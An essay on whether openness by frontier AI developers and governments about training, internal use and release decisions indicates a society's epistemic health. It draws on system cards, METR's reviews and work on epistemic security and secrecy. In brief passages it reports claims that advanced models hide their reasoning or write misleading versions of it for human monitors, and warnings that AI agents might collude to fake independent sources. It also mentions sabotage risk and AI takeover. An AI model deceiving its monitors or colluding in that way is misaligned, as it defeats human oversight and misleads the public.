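# Public transparency of AI developers and governments as an indicator of societal epistemic health

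## Who knows what about frontier AI

A frontier AI developer, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta, is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest level of general capability. A model is the trained system inside a product such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. A developer usually has several models at once, some available to customers and some only to its own staff. Developers' decisions about their models, and governments' decisions about developers, affect people who have no part in making them. Public transparency is the degree to which the public can find, understand, check and use information about these decisions and the evidence behind them. One claim about transparency is that how much developers and governments disclose indicates how well a society can reason about AI.

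Developers hold most of the information about frontier AI. Details about the technology and its risks have come mainly from the companies, as KSL noted in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, and the Trump administration has encouraged them to police themselves. Governments can ask a developer for information, press it to change its plans, and keep what they learn to themselves. Third-party evaluators are outside organisations that test a developer's models or examine its practices. The most frequently mentioned is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though the companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Journalists report what staff tell them and companies have not published. The public is everyone else,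 including most of the world's AI researchers.

### What developers publish

A *system card* is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its capabilities, tests and safeguards. For example, in its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported that it was releasing the model with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. It rated the risk from automated AI research as low and cited outside tests by METR that were consistent with that rating. It also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting against its makers' intentions) from "very low" to "low", saying that recent incidents had left it less certain.

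A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI calls its framework the Preparedness Framework. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of a model named Astra because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the framework's "critical" threshold, as Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anyone who had read the framework could see which rule OpenAI was applying. OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the time because most of the text dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still hypothetical.

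A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Some of Anthropic's published risk reports come close to one. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2025) examines an early example, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by two of its models, in use inside and outside the company, was very low but not negligible. Once a developer has set out its reasoning, outsiders can find fault with it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the discussion of automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied in part on a survey about how its models were being used, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, the granularity of its questions and its framing.

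*Internal deployment* is a company's internal use of its own model, often before or without public release. Anthropic described a case in August 2026, which Axios covered in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Model 2 appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, the strongest model Anthropic had announced. Staff used it heavily for coding, generating data and agentic work, in which a model carries out a many-step task by itself. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, and system cards normally come out with products, so the public learned of it from a risk report.

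### Models that only their makers can use

By November 2026, the gap between internal and public models had become news. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios that both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than anything they had released and were struggling to make them safe enough for the public. People inside and outside the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Some insiders thought the control problem could be fixed, while others disagreed and wanted training to stop.

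Mills relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the debates. That many sources are strong evidence that the debates took place, but much weaker evidence that the worried employees are right, because readers can't tell what each source had seen or how many colleagues would disagree. The companies' replies help a little. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. Neither spokesperson disputed that stronger models existed.

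The gap between what insiders and the public know about frontier AI can be shown without anonymous testimony. METR spent about eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, in The Indian Express, reports that METR learned of three unreleased models, Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training runs had ended between July and October. In informal polls on Slack, employees with access to the most capable of them estimated that it made them about twelve times as productive, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR gave these polls little weight because people answered with little effort and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company equally.

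In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal figures for log-perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text (lower is better). On OpenAI's scale, GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's chart has a further drop between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model. Log-perplexity covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data, so it does not reflect later improvements. Pachocki also concedes that figures from different developers are hard to compare. Microsoft followed with a figure for one of its models, and at the end of November thezvi was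 still calling on Anthropic to do the same.

The unreleased models matter to outsiders because they change the answers to questions of public interest, such as whether AI progress is speeding up. In its system card for Haiku 5.5, a released model, Anthropic put its rate of improvement at 1.7 times the earlier rate. METR, which could include the unreleased models, estimated 1.9 times for the period since October 2025. The two estimates are compatible, since METR's 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and the 1.7 estimate already indicates a marked acceleration. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, therefore went too far when he concluded, in a comment that thezvi quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that the acceleration shows only when one counts the internal models. The difference lies more in how much a reader can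 check, because METR could compare the new models' scores with the old ones and a reader of the system card could not.

### Who decides

The most important choices here are whether to train a model, deploy it internally, release it or pause. These are *key decisions*, meaning they change the risks or benefits that other people bear. Developers make most of them alone. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos to a limited group and withheld it from general release because it could help hackers. Later that year, Anthropic stopped some of its riskier training on pre-release models for several weeks and told the public afterwards in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It didn't need anyone outside the company to agree to either step, or to its decision to let staff work with Model 2.

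The US government sometimes knows about a frontier model's capabilities before its release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that in June the White House, which already knew something of what OpenAI's next model could do, asked the company to limit its release. OpenAI planned a limited rollout, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement. Anthropic had by then revoked access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a Commerce Department directive. The government can therefore intervene, sometimes at short notice, but both interventions concerned who outside the company could use a model. Training and internal use come earlier, and a developer can use a model internally for months before the question of release arises. Unreleased models were behind the July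 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, so a model can harm outsiders before its release.

### Staff, officials and the public

Company staff know the most, but some know things that others don't, and some things nobody in the company knows. Anthropic wrote that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in those in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in capability. Employees at several developers told Mills that their executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks. Her sources also described advanced models that hide their reasoning or write out a misleading version of it for human monitors. If that is right, developers also lack some of the information the public lacks, and disclosure could not supply it.

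Some government officials know more about frontier AI than others. The White House received a briefing on at least one model before its release. In Congress, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Brian Schatz reacted to the Axios article on the day it came out, and Casar said the public should hear from the employees directly, as IBTimes UK reported in *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Their reaction suggests that they lacked good information, though it does not prove that they had known nothing before. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, wrote that outside observers and policymakers find it hard to get a strong sense of how fast AI is advancing because most of the research happens inside the companies. ETV Bharat reproduced his statement in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

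The public depends on what better-informed parties pass on, often in reduced form. Anthropic's August risk report has a public and a private version. The public version acknowledged that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR could read. The private central estimate was also just below two, and Anthropic thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public version reports the central estimate fairly but omits this doubt. METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but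 thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Someone who had read only the public version would have had little basis for raising that objection.

An evaluator can inform the public only as far as its agreement with the developer allows. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR had access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and it could state that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the material could speed up other developers. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work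 harder to check, but defended them. The public, which previously had only the company's word, now has an independent opinion but must take much of it on trust.

### The claim

Transformer's 2025 article *We need to know what's happening with AI* makes an early version of the argument that public knowledge about AI bears on how well a society makes decisions. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing safety results, and OpenAI had issued no system card for GPT-4.1. The article cites two AI governance researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, who held that deliberate regulation is impossible if the public, and even many experts, have no idea what companies are building. One can agree that a lack of information causes a society to decide badly and still doubt that transparency is a good sign of how well it decides, because the amount of information available may not show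 how well informed people are.

The claim is that the openness of frontier AI developers and governments with the public about their key decisions is an indicator of a society's epistemic health. An indicator is something observable that people use as evidence about something they cannot measure directly. Epistemic health is a society's capacity to form accurate beliefs on matters it must decide, correct its errors and act on what it knows.

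Using transparency as an indicator of epistemic health raises four questions. The first is what epistemic health consists of, and what a developer or government must do to count as transparent, given that a public document can still leave out the evidence. The second is whether people who can see more reason better together. The third is how to measure transparency, including which disclosures to count, how to check them and how much a delay should matter. The fourth is when a transparency score supports a conclusion about a whole society and when it misleads. For example, in November 2026 the public learned about the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI because employees talked to a reporter, and a score for what the two companies disclose would not reflect that.

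## What epistemic health means for a society

A society's epistemic health has five parts. First, someone has to produce reliable information. Second, the information has to reach the people who need it. Third, those people have to notice it, understand it, and believe it as far as the evidence warrants. Fourth, someone has to find and correct the errors that get through. Fifth, decision-makers have to use what the society knows.

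A failure in one part can cancel success in the others. For example, METR criticized the survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. That correction improves a society's decisions only if officials, customers or voters hear of it and are willing to change their minds.

Correction and use belong on the list because a society can produce and distribute plenty of good information without correcting its errors or acting on what it knows. *Verification, deliberation, accountability*, a report on what it calls "epistemic collapse", starts from the premise that a democracy needs all three things its title names. Verification is a large part of correction, and accountability gives decision-makers a reason to act on what others have found out.

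### Epistemic security

The established concept nearest to epistemic health is epistemic security. Seger, Avin and colleagues (2020), in the Alan Turing Institute report *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, call a society epistemically secure if it reliably averts threats to the way it produces, distributes, acquires and assesses reliable information. A democracy needs these processes in order to coordinate. During the Covid-19 pandemic, most people had to accept a vaccine for it to end the pandemic, and few democratic governments would have made it compulsory. As one of the report's co-authors wrote in *The greatest security threat of the post-truth age* (The Star, 2022), a safe vaccine was not enough, because people also had to believe in it and in those who recommended it.

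The threats come from people who spread falsehoods. Seger and colleagues divide these people into adversaries, who mean to mislead, and blunderers, who do not. The Star's example of an adversary is a political campaign that makes a deepfake (a realistic fake video or recording) of a rival candidate. Its example of a blunderer is a vaccine researcher worried about side effects, whose slightly alarmist remark in an interview spreads on social media and sets off a campaign against vaccination.

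Such people do more damage where a society is already vulnerable, and Seger and colleagues describe three ways in which modern societies are. Abundant information spreads attention thin, so people who want an audience sacrifice accuracy to get noticed. Insular communities form quickly and reject information that challenges their views. New technology also makes sources harder to judge, because people usually rely on cues such as tone of voice or how many others seem to believe something, and software can now fake both. The Dominican scholar Vincent of Beauvais complained about the number of books in 1255, so abundance alone can't show that things have got worse. But it is now easier for anyone to publish, and readers can check less of what is published.

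Seger and colleagues warn against addressing these problems separately, since a fix for one may worsen another. For example, warnings about deepfakes should make fakes less persuasive, but they also make it easier to dismiss genuine recordings. Seger's *Exploring epistemic security* reports that people have already used allegations of faked video to justify a coup in Gabon and to clear a Malaysian cabinet minister. The 2020 report therefore recommends mapping the whole system through which a society gets its information, then looking for weak points as an adversary would.

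Epistemic health is broader than this kind of security. A society could resist every attempt to mislead it and still know little because nobody had done the research, or know a great deal and fail to act on it. How much health a society needs also depends on the risks it faces. Seger (2023), in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?*, argues that epistemic security deserves priority among global catastrophic risks (GCRs) because the level of security a society needs to prepare for and respond to its risks is rising, not because the present state is especially dire. If she is right, a society can become less able to cope even while its newspapers, universities and statistics offices stay as good as ever.

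### The 2026 crisis scenarios

*Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (Seger, 2026), a report for the British think tank Demos, defines epistemic security more positively, as a society's shared ability to produce and handle information that people can rely on. This definition is closer to epistemic health. The report also treats the systems that carry information as infrastructure, like power or water, whose failure can start a crisis or make one worse.

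Seger describes the method in *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (2026). In September 2025, Demos and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security brought together 30 experts from industry, academia and government to develop four fictional crises. The first was a run on British banks, and the second was a far-right chemical attack that was blamed on a minority community through deepfakes and coordinated disinformation. In the third, AI contributed to a breakdown of the legal system caused by corrupted digital records and unverifiable evidence. In the fourth, a foreign power used its control of digital infrastructure to cripple essential services.

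The bank run scenario shows how the parts of epistemic health can fail one after another. Hostile states first wear down confidence in the banks with exaggerated but plausible stories. Small thefts from accounts then come to light. The thefts are real, but propagandists present them as proof of a cover-up, and people stop believing official reassurances. Withdrawals overload the banks' systems, and one bank needs emergency support from the Treasury, which the public takes as confirmation that the banks are collapsing. Something similar happened on a small scale in 2019, when rumours on WhatsApp led customers of Metro Bank to withdraw money although the bank was solvent. The rumours were credible partly because the bank's share price had fallen.

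When the experts tried out remedies on their maps of the four crises, the same seven areas came up each time: local and regional news, media literacy, ways to establish where content comes from, cybersecurity, the management of AI risks, crisis rules for online platforms, and government preparedness. Demos (2025) had already called for clearer responsibility within government and for media policy that supports the domestic supply of information. Cybersecurity is the least obvious item on the list, but it belongs there because media literacy cannot restore court records that someone has corrupted.

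Scenarios of this kind show how a failure could unfold but give little evidence of how likely it is. Seger points out that earlier exercises anticipated communication failures like those of the COVID-19 pandemic. The newsletter Distillations/Constellations' *dinner parties and information ecosystems* (2026) notes that one from 2018 featured a global pandemic with speculation about its origin and a great deal of disinformation. This is some evidence that such exercises are useful for prediction, but many other people had also expected a pandemic, and the evidence would be stronger alongside a count of the scenarios that have not come true.

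### Trust, agreement, education and misinformation

Trust in institutions, agreement, education and an absence of misinformation usually help a society to reason, but a society can have any of them and still be in poor epistemic health. They are easy to mistake for epistemic health because they are easier to observe.

Trust helps when the trusted party deserves it and is really the one speaking. Seger mentions a person who put £76,000 into a non-existent investment fund because of a fake video of Martin Lewis, a British financial journalist. The victim's trust in Lewis may have been reasonable. Low trust can also be healthy, if the party doesn't deserve more. Only 43% of Britons believe their government is trustworthy, and whether this is a bad sign depends on how trustworthy the government is.

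People can agree on something false. In 2017, two men shouting at each other on a platform at Oxford Circus in London led to a stampede among Christmas shoppers. False reports of gunshots were spreading on Twitter, and a crowd already nervous about terrorism acted on them. Seger uses the case to show that panic can occur without a real danger. Agreement can also be faked. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, warn that AI agents might collude to generate material that seems to come from several independent sources. Agreement is good evidence when people have reached their views at least partly independently. This condition also matters for the jury theorem, a mathematical result about majority votes.

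Education gives people some of the skills they need to take in information, but it doesn't remove the motive to believe what suits them or stop them from misleading others. The vaccine researcher in The Star's example has far more training than the people the researcher alarms, who listen because of that training. Lukas Finnveden, who writes about the effects of advanced AI, argues in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) that present-day societies reason substantially worse than they could. He blames this partly on political and self-serving incentives, which distort beliefs even where there is enough evidence and enough able people.

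An absence of misinformation may mean only that there is no information at all. After an act of violence in Southport, in the north of England, in 2024, official reporting came late. Invented stories about the perpetrator's identity filled the gap and fed riots against Muslims and migrants. The public was already badly placed before any false story appeared. GFMD's *Epistemic security* distinguishes the quality of content, which it calls information integrity, from the stability of the system through which a society comes to know things. Similarly, while Anthropic's staff were working with Model 2, anyone who judged the state of AI from the products on sale would have underestimated it, even though nobody had lied.

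### Healthy on one subject and not on another

A country's epistemic health can differ from one subject to another. *Assessing National Information Ecosystems* (Wanless, Lai and Hicks, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes information ecosystems as communities that share ideas and the technology to communicate them. These ecosystems overlap, and some sit inside others, as a university sits inside a country. The people who study, report on and make decisions about vaccines are mostly different from those who do so for AI, and one group may do its work well while the other does it badly.

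Mistakes also take longer to discover in some subjects than in others. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether the forecast was right, while someone who predicts the social effects of a new technology may wait decades and then find the result open to dispute. Finnveden draws a similar contrast between building technology and understanding the world, which for him includes forecasting, policy and strategy. Builders usually get better feedback from experiments, can make more precise mathematical models, and work on problems that are less political and easier to divide into parts. He admits exceptions to all of this, but the contrast suggests how a society could become very good at building AI while remaining poor at judging how AI will affect it.

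To be epistemically healthy about AI, a society would need evidence that keeps up with the technology, which is difficult even for developers, as Anthropic found with Model 2. The evidence would also have to reach people outside the companies who can interpret a figure such as log-perplexity and explain it to others. To correct mistakes, the society would need safety claims precise enough to turn out wrong, and critics who can point out errors without losing their livelihood or their access. For AI systems that do research, Finnveden suggests that several technically capable institutions with different political affiliations should check how trustworthy the methods are, so that as many people as possible have a checker they trust. The same arrangement would suit developers' claims about risk. Decision-makers would also need the information before a developer trains a model, rather than when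 it wants to release one.

Finnveden argues that hardly anyone in power wants AI systems to take control from humans, so if it happened, it would mostly be because powerful people had underestimated the risk. He writes that his probability of such a takeover would more than halve if he expected people to hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about it. (Beliefs are well calibrated if, for example, things someone gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.) This is one person's judgement, and readers who think the risk is small will see less to gain from accurate beliefs about it. But they can still accept accuracy as the standard, because a public that greatly overestimated the danger would also be in poor epistemic health.

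### How good and bad epistemics reinforce themselves

Finnveden also argues that a society's epistemics, meaning how it finds things out and decides what to believe, can improve or deteriorate in a self-reinforcing way. He observes that people often choose to learn the truth if the choice is clear enough, but they already need some skill to tell which methods lead to it. Skilled people adopt better methods and become more skilled, while others can't tell a careful source from a careless one, choose badly and are worse placed the next time.

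Both processes have familiar examples. Seventeenth-century scientific societies and instruments helped later scientists find errors faster, including errors in the instruments. A cult that makes its members cut contact with doubting relatives loses the people most likely to correct its mistakes.

People who hold a belief expect a good method to confirm it, so they may welcome a method before it has produced results and turn against it when the results contradict them. Agreeing on how to judge a disputed question, such as whether AI is speeding up its own development, should therefore be easier before the answer is known.

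AI could strengthen either process. Copying software costs almost nothing, so AI systems that reliably sought the truth could make research and checking much cheaper. Experimenters can also control what an AI system has seen, so they could repeatedly test which ways of reasoning work best. But Finnveden notes that people who leave every important decision to AI have less reason to keep their own beliefs sound. Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research describe how false beliefs could also spread through AI agents. In their example, an agent preparing a report on market sentiment picks up a made-up story that a company is about to collapse and reports it as news, and other agents absorb the report and pass it on. If most people rely on agents that learned from overlapping data, many agents may make the same mistake, and few will be left to notice it. There could also be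 more material than humans can check, so that they need AI to check AI. Their paper also lists benefits, including large-scale fact-checking and agents that argue the opposing case when a team agrees too easily.

Finnveden presents the feedback argument as plausible but less solid than his case that AI will greatly affect how societies reason. Some forces work against runaway decline. Sufficiently wrong beliefs tend to lead to serious failures, and rivals have a strong incentive to point out each other's errors. Finding out which forces are stronger would require tracking a society's epistemic health over many years, and nobody yet knows how to measure it.

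### Attempts at measurement

Wanless and colleagues propose one of the most systematic schemes so far. They wanted baselines like climate scientists' records of temperatures and water levels, so that a later observer could say what a new technology or law had changed. They reviewed 133 existing indices, consulted 33 researchers from 20 countries and considered 124 possible factors. A factor qualified if it was feasible to measure, repeatable, quantifiable and comparable across cultures.

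The result has sixteen subcategories in three groups: people, technologies and outputs. The people group includes demographics and capacity, meaning skills such as literacy, numeracy and problem-solving with digital tools. Technologies include the devices people own, available services and how often networks fail. Outputs include advertising, content that platforms remove, the range of media, closures of news outlets and what people read and watch.

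Much of the data does not exist yet. The OECD has tested adults' skills, but only sporadically, and few countries have taken part more than twice. Wanless and colleagues leave open how much weight each factor should have. They also concede that nobody has identified the key conditions for a healthy system, and hope that enough national baselines will eventually reveal them. Until those conditions are known, some of the numbers are hard to interpret. If platforms remove more posts, users may be posting more falsehoods, moderators may have become more careful, or a government may be pressuring the platforms.

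The scheme mostly does not assess the substance of what people publish, because such assessments are hard to make at scale and easy to politicise. This keeps scores comparable between countries, but it also means that none of the sixteen subcategories measures whether people's beliefs are true. A country could score well on all sixteen even if its people were badly mistaken about frontier AI. The scheme covers the production and distribution of information fairly well, and uptake in part. It covers very little about correction, apart from platforms' fact-checking, and nothing about whether governments use what their societies know.

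Marchal and colleagues state that "quantifying collective epistemic health is an open problem". They suggest following users over long periods, observing how shared stores of knowledge change when a new AI agent arrives, and simulating a social network of AI agents to see whether the agents notice and undo an attempt to delete the evidence of a historical event. They caution that in any long-term study, a loss of skill may take years to show, and by then the technology will have changed so much that the findings may no longer apply. People also disagree about the goal, so those who want almost no limits on speech would interpret the same figures differently from those who want to restrict its harmful forms.

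Narrower tests are more promising. Finnveden proposes testing whether an AI system misleads people by checking whether they answer questions on a topic better or worse after discussing related topics with it. Researchers could similarly test a public's knowledge of AI by asking questions whose answers are later revealed, such as whether a given developer has a model well ahead of anything on sale. The scores would cover only one subject at one time, but they would measure the accuracy of beliefs directly, and researchers could check a proposed indicator such as transparency against them.

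## What counts as transparency to the public

Researchers would have to agree on what counts as transparency before they could compare it with what people know about AI. A definition that starts with what an organisation discloses, to whom, when, and how it can be checked is better than one based on the volume of published material, because a developer can publish hundreds of pages and omit the one fact that would change readers' minds.

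An organisation is transparent to the public about a key decision to the extent that it meets four conditions:

- It shows the decision, the reasons and the evidence, and states what it is holding back.
- The people whom the decision affects, and those who advise or represent them, can find and understand what it shows.
- They receive it early enough to influence the decision or protect themselves.
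- They can check it without relying on the organisation's word.

All four are matters of degree, but doing well on one doesn't make up for failing another completely. Excellent evidence is of little use to the public if it comes out ten years after the decision.

The timing condition comes from Pozen's *Deep Secrecy* (2010), a law article about state secrets. Pozen imagines a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister, which the public hears about immediately after the killing. He would still call the plot a deep secret, because nobody outside had a chance to object while officials were deciding. Similarly, a system card published with a model can help customers decide whether to use it, but it comes too late to affect the developer's own decisions about training, internal use and release.

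### Intelligent openness

The conditions about understanding and checking resemble a standard that scientists proposed for research data, which also suits a system card. *Science as an open enterprise* (2012), a report from the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, argued that "mere disclosure" of data has very little value. It said data must be accessible, intelligible, assessable and usable, and called this intelligent openness. Geoffrey Boulton, who chaired the report's working group, applied the same four criteria to the evidence behind scientific claims in general in the Royal Society's *Exploiting data revolution is key to scientific and economic progress*.

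Information is accessible if people can readily find it. A system card on a developer's public website meets this standard, but OpenAI failed to meet it with GPT-4.1 because it issued no card. In 2013, the G8 science ministers and the heads of national academies listed "discoverable" as a separate requirement, according to the Royal Society's *Science 2.0 consultation response* (2014). This requirement is useful because a card can be free to download even if most of the people it concerns don't know it exists.

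Information is intelligible if the people who want to examine it can understand it, so intelligibility depends on the audience. A machine-learning researcher can interpret a log-perplexity of 0.76, while most legislators would need someone to explain what changes at that level. The Royal Society concedes that serving non-specialists takes far more effort than serving fellow specialists.

Information is assessable if readers can judge how reliable it is and how far to trust the people behind it. The Royal Society wants readers to know whether a claim is evidence or speculation, who paid for the work and what interests the authors have. A system card should therefore state who ran each test, how many attempts the model had and which conclusions rest on staff opinion. If it cites METR, it should also state what METR does and doesn't receive from developers. Even then, usually only an expert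 can judge the authors' competence, and the Royal Society expects everyone else to rely on peer review. System cards don't normally go through peer review, so outside critics have to review them after publication.

Information is usable if others can do something new with it. When an unusual strain of *E. coli* broke out in Hamburg in 2011, scientists released a draft of its genome under an open licence. Within a week, researchers elsewhere had filed two dozen reports on the strain, in time to help contain the outbreak. A system card would be usable if another laboratory could repeat the tests or compare the scores with a rival model's. Usability is probably the hardest of the four conditions for a card to meet, because developers keep some test questions secret so that future models don't learn the answers, and outsiders can't run a model that isn't on sale.

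The Royal Society also wanted the data behind a journal article to be published with the article. Google did not meet an equivalent standard when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before the safety results. But the Royal Society accepts secrecy that protects commercial value, privacy, safety or security. A developer can therefore omit from its model card details that would help someone make a pathogen and still be open with the public, as long as it says what kind of material it left out and why.

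### Explanations, weights, regulators and publicity

Public transparency is about organisations, while explainability is about whether people can see why a model gave a particular answer. *AI and transparency* (Aula and Erkkilä, 2024) cites Jenna Burrell's distinction between three sources of opacity: the secrecy of organisations, the skill needed to understand the technology, and the models themselves. Explainability mainly helps with the last. If Claude recommends one medicine over another, the patient can't learn from even a perfect explanation whether Anthropic tested the model properly before releasing it. Users care about both, and a focus group member quoted in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) asked "Who is going to hold them responsible?" about AI companies.

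Some developers release a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model and test the developer's claims about it. But weights contain no record of why the developer released the model, what it found in its own tests or what it is training now, so a developer can publish them and still score badly on transparency.

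Confidential reporting to a regulator can improve decisions without informing the public. The Royal Society gives the example of Britain's medicines regulator, which has well-defined rules for the data it must receive before it licenses a clinical trial. A patient support group might want the same data, but it is harder to decide what the company can responsibly release to them and in what form. The public also can't always get information by requesting it. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem*, American freedom-of-information laws do not directly apply to the private companies that supply AI to the government.

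Public relations is harder to separate from transparency, because a company's publicity can contain real information. Outsiders learned something new from OpenAI's log-perplexity figures, which nobody had required the company to publish. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, contrast formal reporting with the occasional blog post or long essay. Formal reports come out regularly and use the same topics and methods each time, so readers can compare years and companies. In publicity, the company chooses the subject, measure and timing, possibly after seeing the results. Readers then can't tell whether a missing figure would have been bad.

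Aula and Erkkilä point out that some people promote transparency to make organisations accountable, while others promote it so that the public will trust AI enough to adopt it. These aims can conflict, since people may trust organisations that don't deserve it, and partial disclosure can give users a false sense of security.

### Withheld, unknown and unknowable

A gap in a system card can mean that the developer is withholding information, as Anthropic did with most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It can also mean that nobody has done the research, or that no research would settle the question. For example, nobody can predict exactly what a model will write when it chooses its words partly at random.

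Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, argues that AI companies blur these differences. She applies the historian Robert Proctor's term "agnotology", the strategic production of ignorance, to AI. Tech Policy Lab's *Distinguished Lecture with Alondra Nelson* (2025) lists some of the methods, including selective transparency and presenting AI's limitations as mysterious. She makes the argument more precise in Harvard's *The 2026 History of Science Frederick A. Jakobiec Public Lecture* (2026), where she separates epistemic uncertainty, which more research could reduce, from stochastic uncertainty, which is inherent. By conflating the two, she argues, companies make opacity they have chosen look like a fact about the technology.

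The Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* also describes vendors who resist disclosing how they validated a system or how its errors are distributed. A vendor can find out both, even if no one understands how the model works. Tech Policy Press' *The Black Box Myth* uses "black box" only for the difficulty of tracing the mathematics by which a model links words. In this sense, the term doesn't cover a company's test records, staff surveys or release decisions.

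Nelson bases her argument on companies' statements, media coverage and scholarly literature. These sources can show that companies blur the distinction, but they are weaker evidence that companies do so on purpose, since a spokesperson may be confused too. Some of the ignorance is genuine, such as Anthropic's uncertainty about Model 2. Anthropic still seems partly responsible for what it doesn't know, because it decides how much to spend on better tests, but more research might fill that gap, while more disclosure wouldn't. Developers could help by labelling each gap as withheld, untested or beyond present methods, which would also give critics a specific claim to dispute.

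### Deep and shallow secrets

Withholding information does less damage if the public knows that something is being withheld. The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele introduced the distinction between deep and shallow secrets in 1988, in a book on private law. Pozen illustrates it with an employee whose boss has held a closed meeting about her performance. The discussion is a shallow secret if she knows about the meeting but not what people said there, and a deep secret if she doesn't know the meeting took place. In 1996, the political scientists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson applied the distinction to governments. Citizens can challenge officials for keeping a secret and demand its disclosure only if they know it exists.

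Pozen treats the depth of a secret as a continuum. A secret is shallower if more people know of it, if they are more varied, if they know more about it and if they learn of it sooner. Variety matters because colleagues with the same training and loyalties may all overlook the same objection. In Pozen's assassination example, a few Justice Department lawyers would probably try to stop the plot, since the law prohibits assassinations, whereas additional CIA officers might not. Likewise, a secret known only to a developer's staff, even hundreds of them, is deeper than one that a few outside evaluators and officials also know.

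A secret's depth also depends on how it is described. During the Second World War, people expected the US government to be developing weapons, but hardly anyone expected an atomic bomb. In the summer of 2026, anyone who followed AI could assume that developers had unreleased models, but far fewer could have guessed that one like Model 2 was already in heavy use. After Anthropic's August risk report, Model 2 was a shallow secret even under this narrower description, because the public knew it existed but could not examine it.

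Freedom-of-information laws do little against deep secrets, because people have to describe the records they want. Pozen prefers rules that make officials disclose the types of action they take, their reasons and their authority for them, but let the details stay secret. Sweden goes further and has government departments list their documents in an official register. *Secret Law* (2018) proposes a similar principle for secret laws: "No Secrets About the Scope of Secret Law". A developer could follow it by publishing its rules on what it redacts and when it tells the public about internal models. The definition of public transparency therefore includes stating what one is holding back.

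Shallow secrets can be harmful. The law professor Jenny-Brooke Condon has examined shallow secrets that conceal illegal or possibly illegal conduct by governments. The public may know for years that such a secret exists without being able to do anything about it. But governments shouldn't aim to make every secret public. *Democracy Beyond Disclosure*, a dissertation in political theory, rejects the idea that governments should in principle disclose as much as possible, and argues that they can have duties of transparency and still be permitted to act in private. Pozen's continuum is compatible with this, since officials can make a secret shallower without revealing its content.

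### Four hard cases

A 200-page report may give specialists all they need to check a developer's claims. Few other people could understand it, but the same is true of most science. As the Royal Society remarks, even an immunologist is likely to have a poor understanding of cosmology. The report serves the public if independent specialists read it, explain it and publicise its faults. If they don't, the developer has been transparent only to specialists. Aula and Erkkilä note that efforts at transparency often lack such a critical audience.

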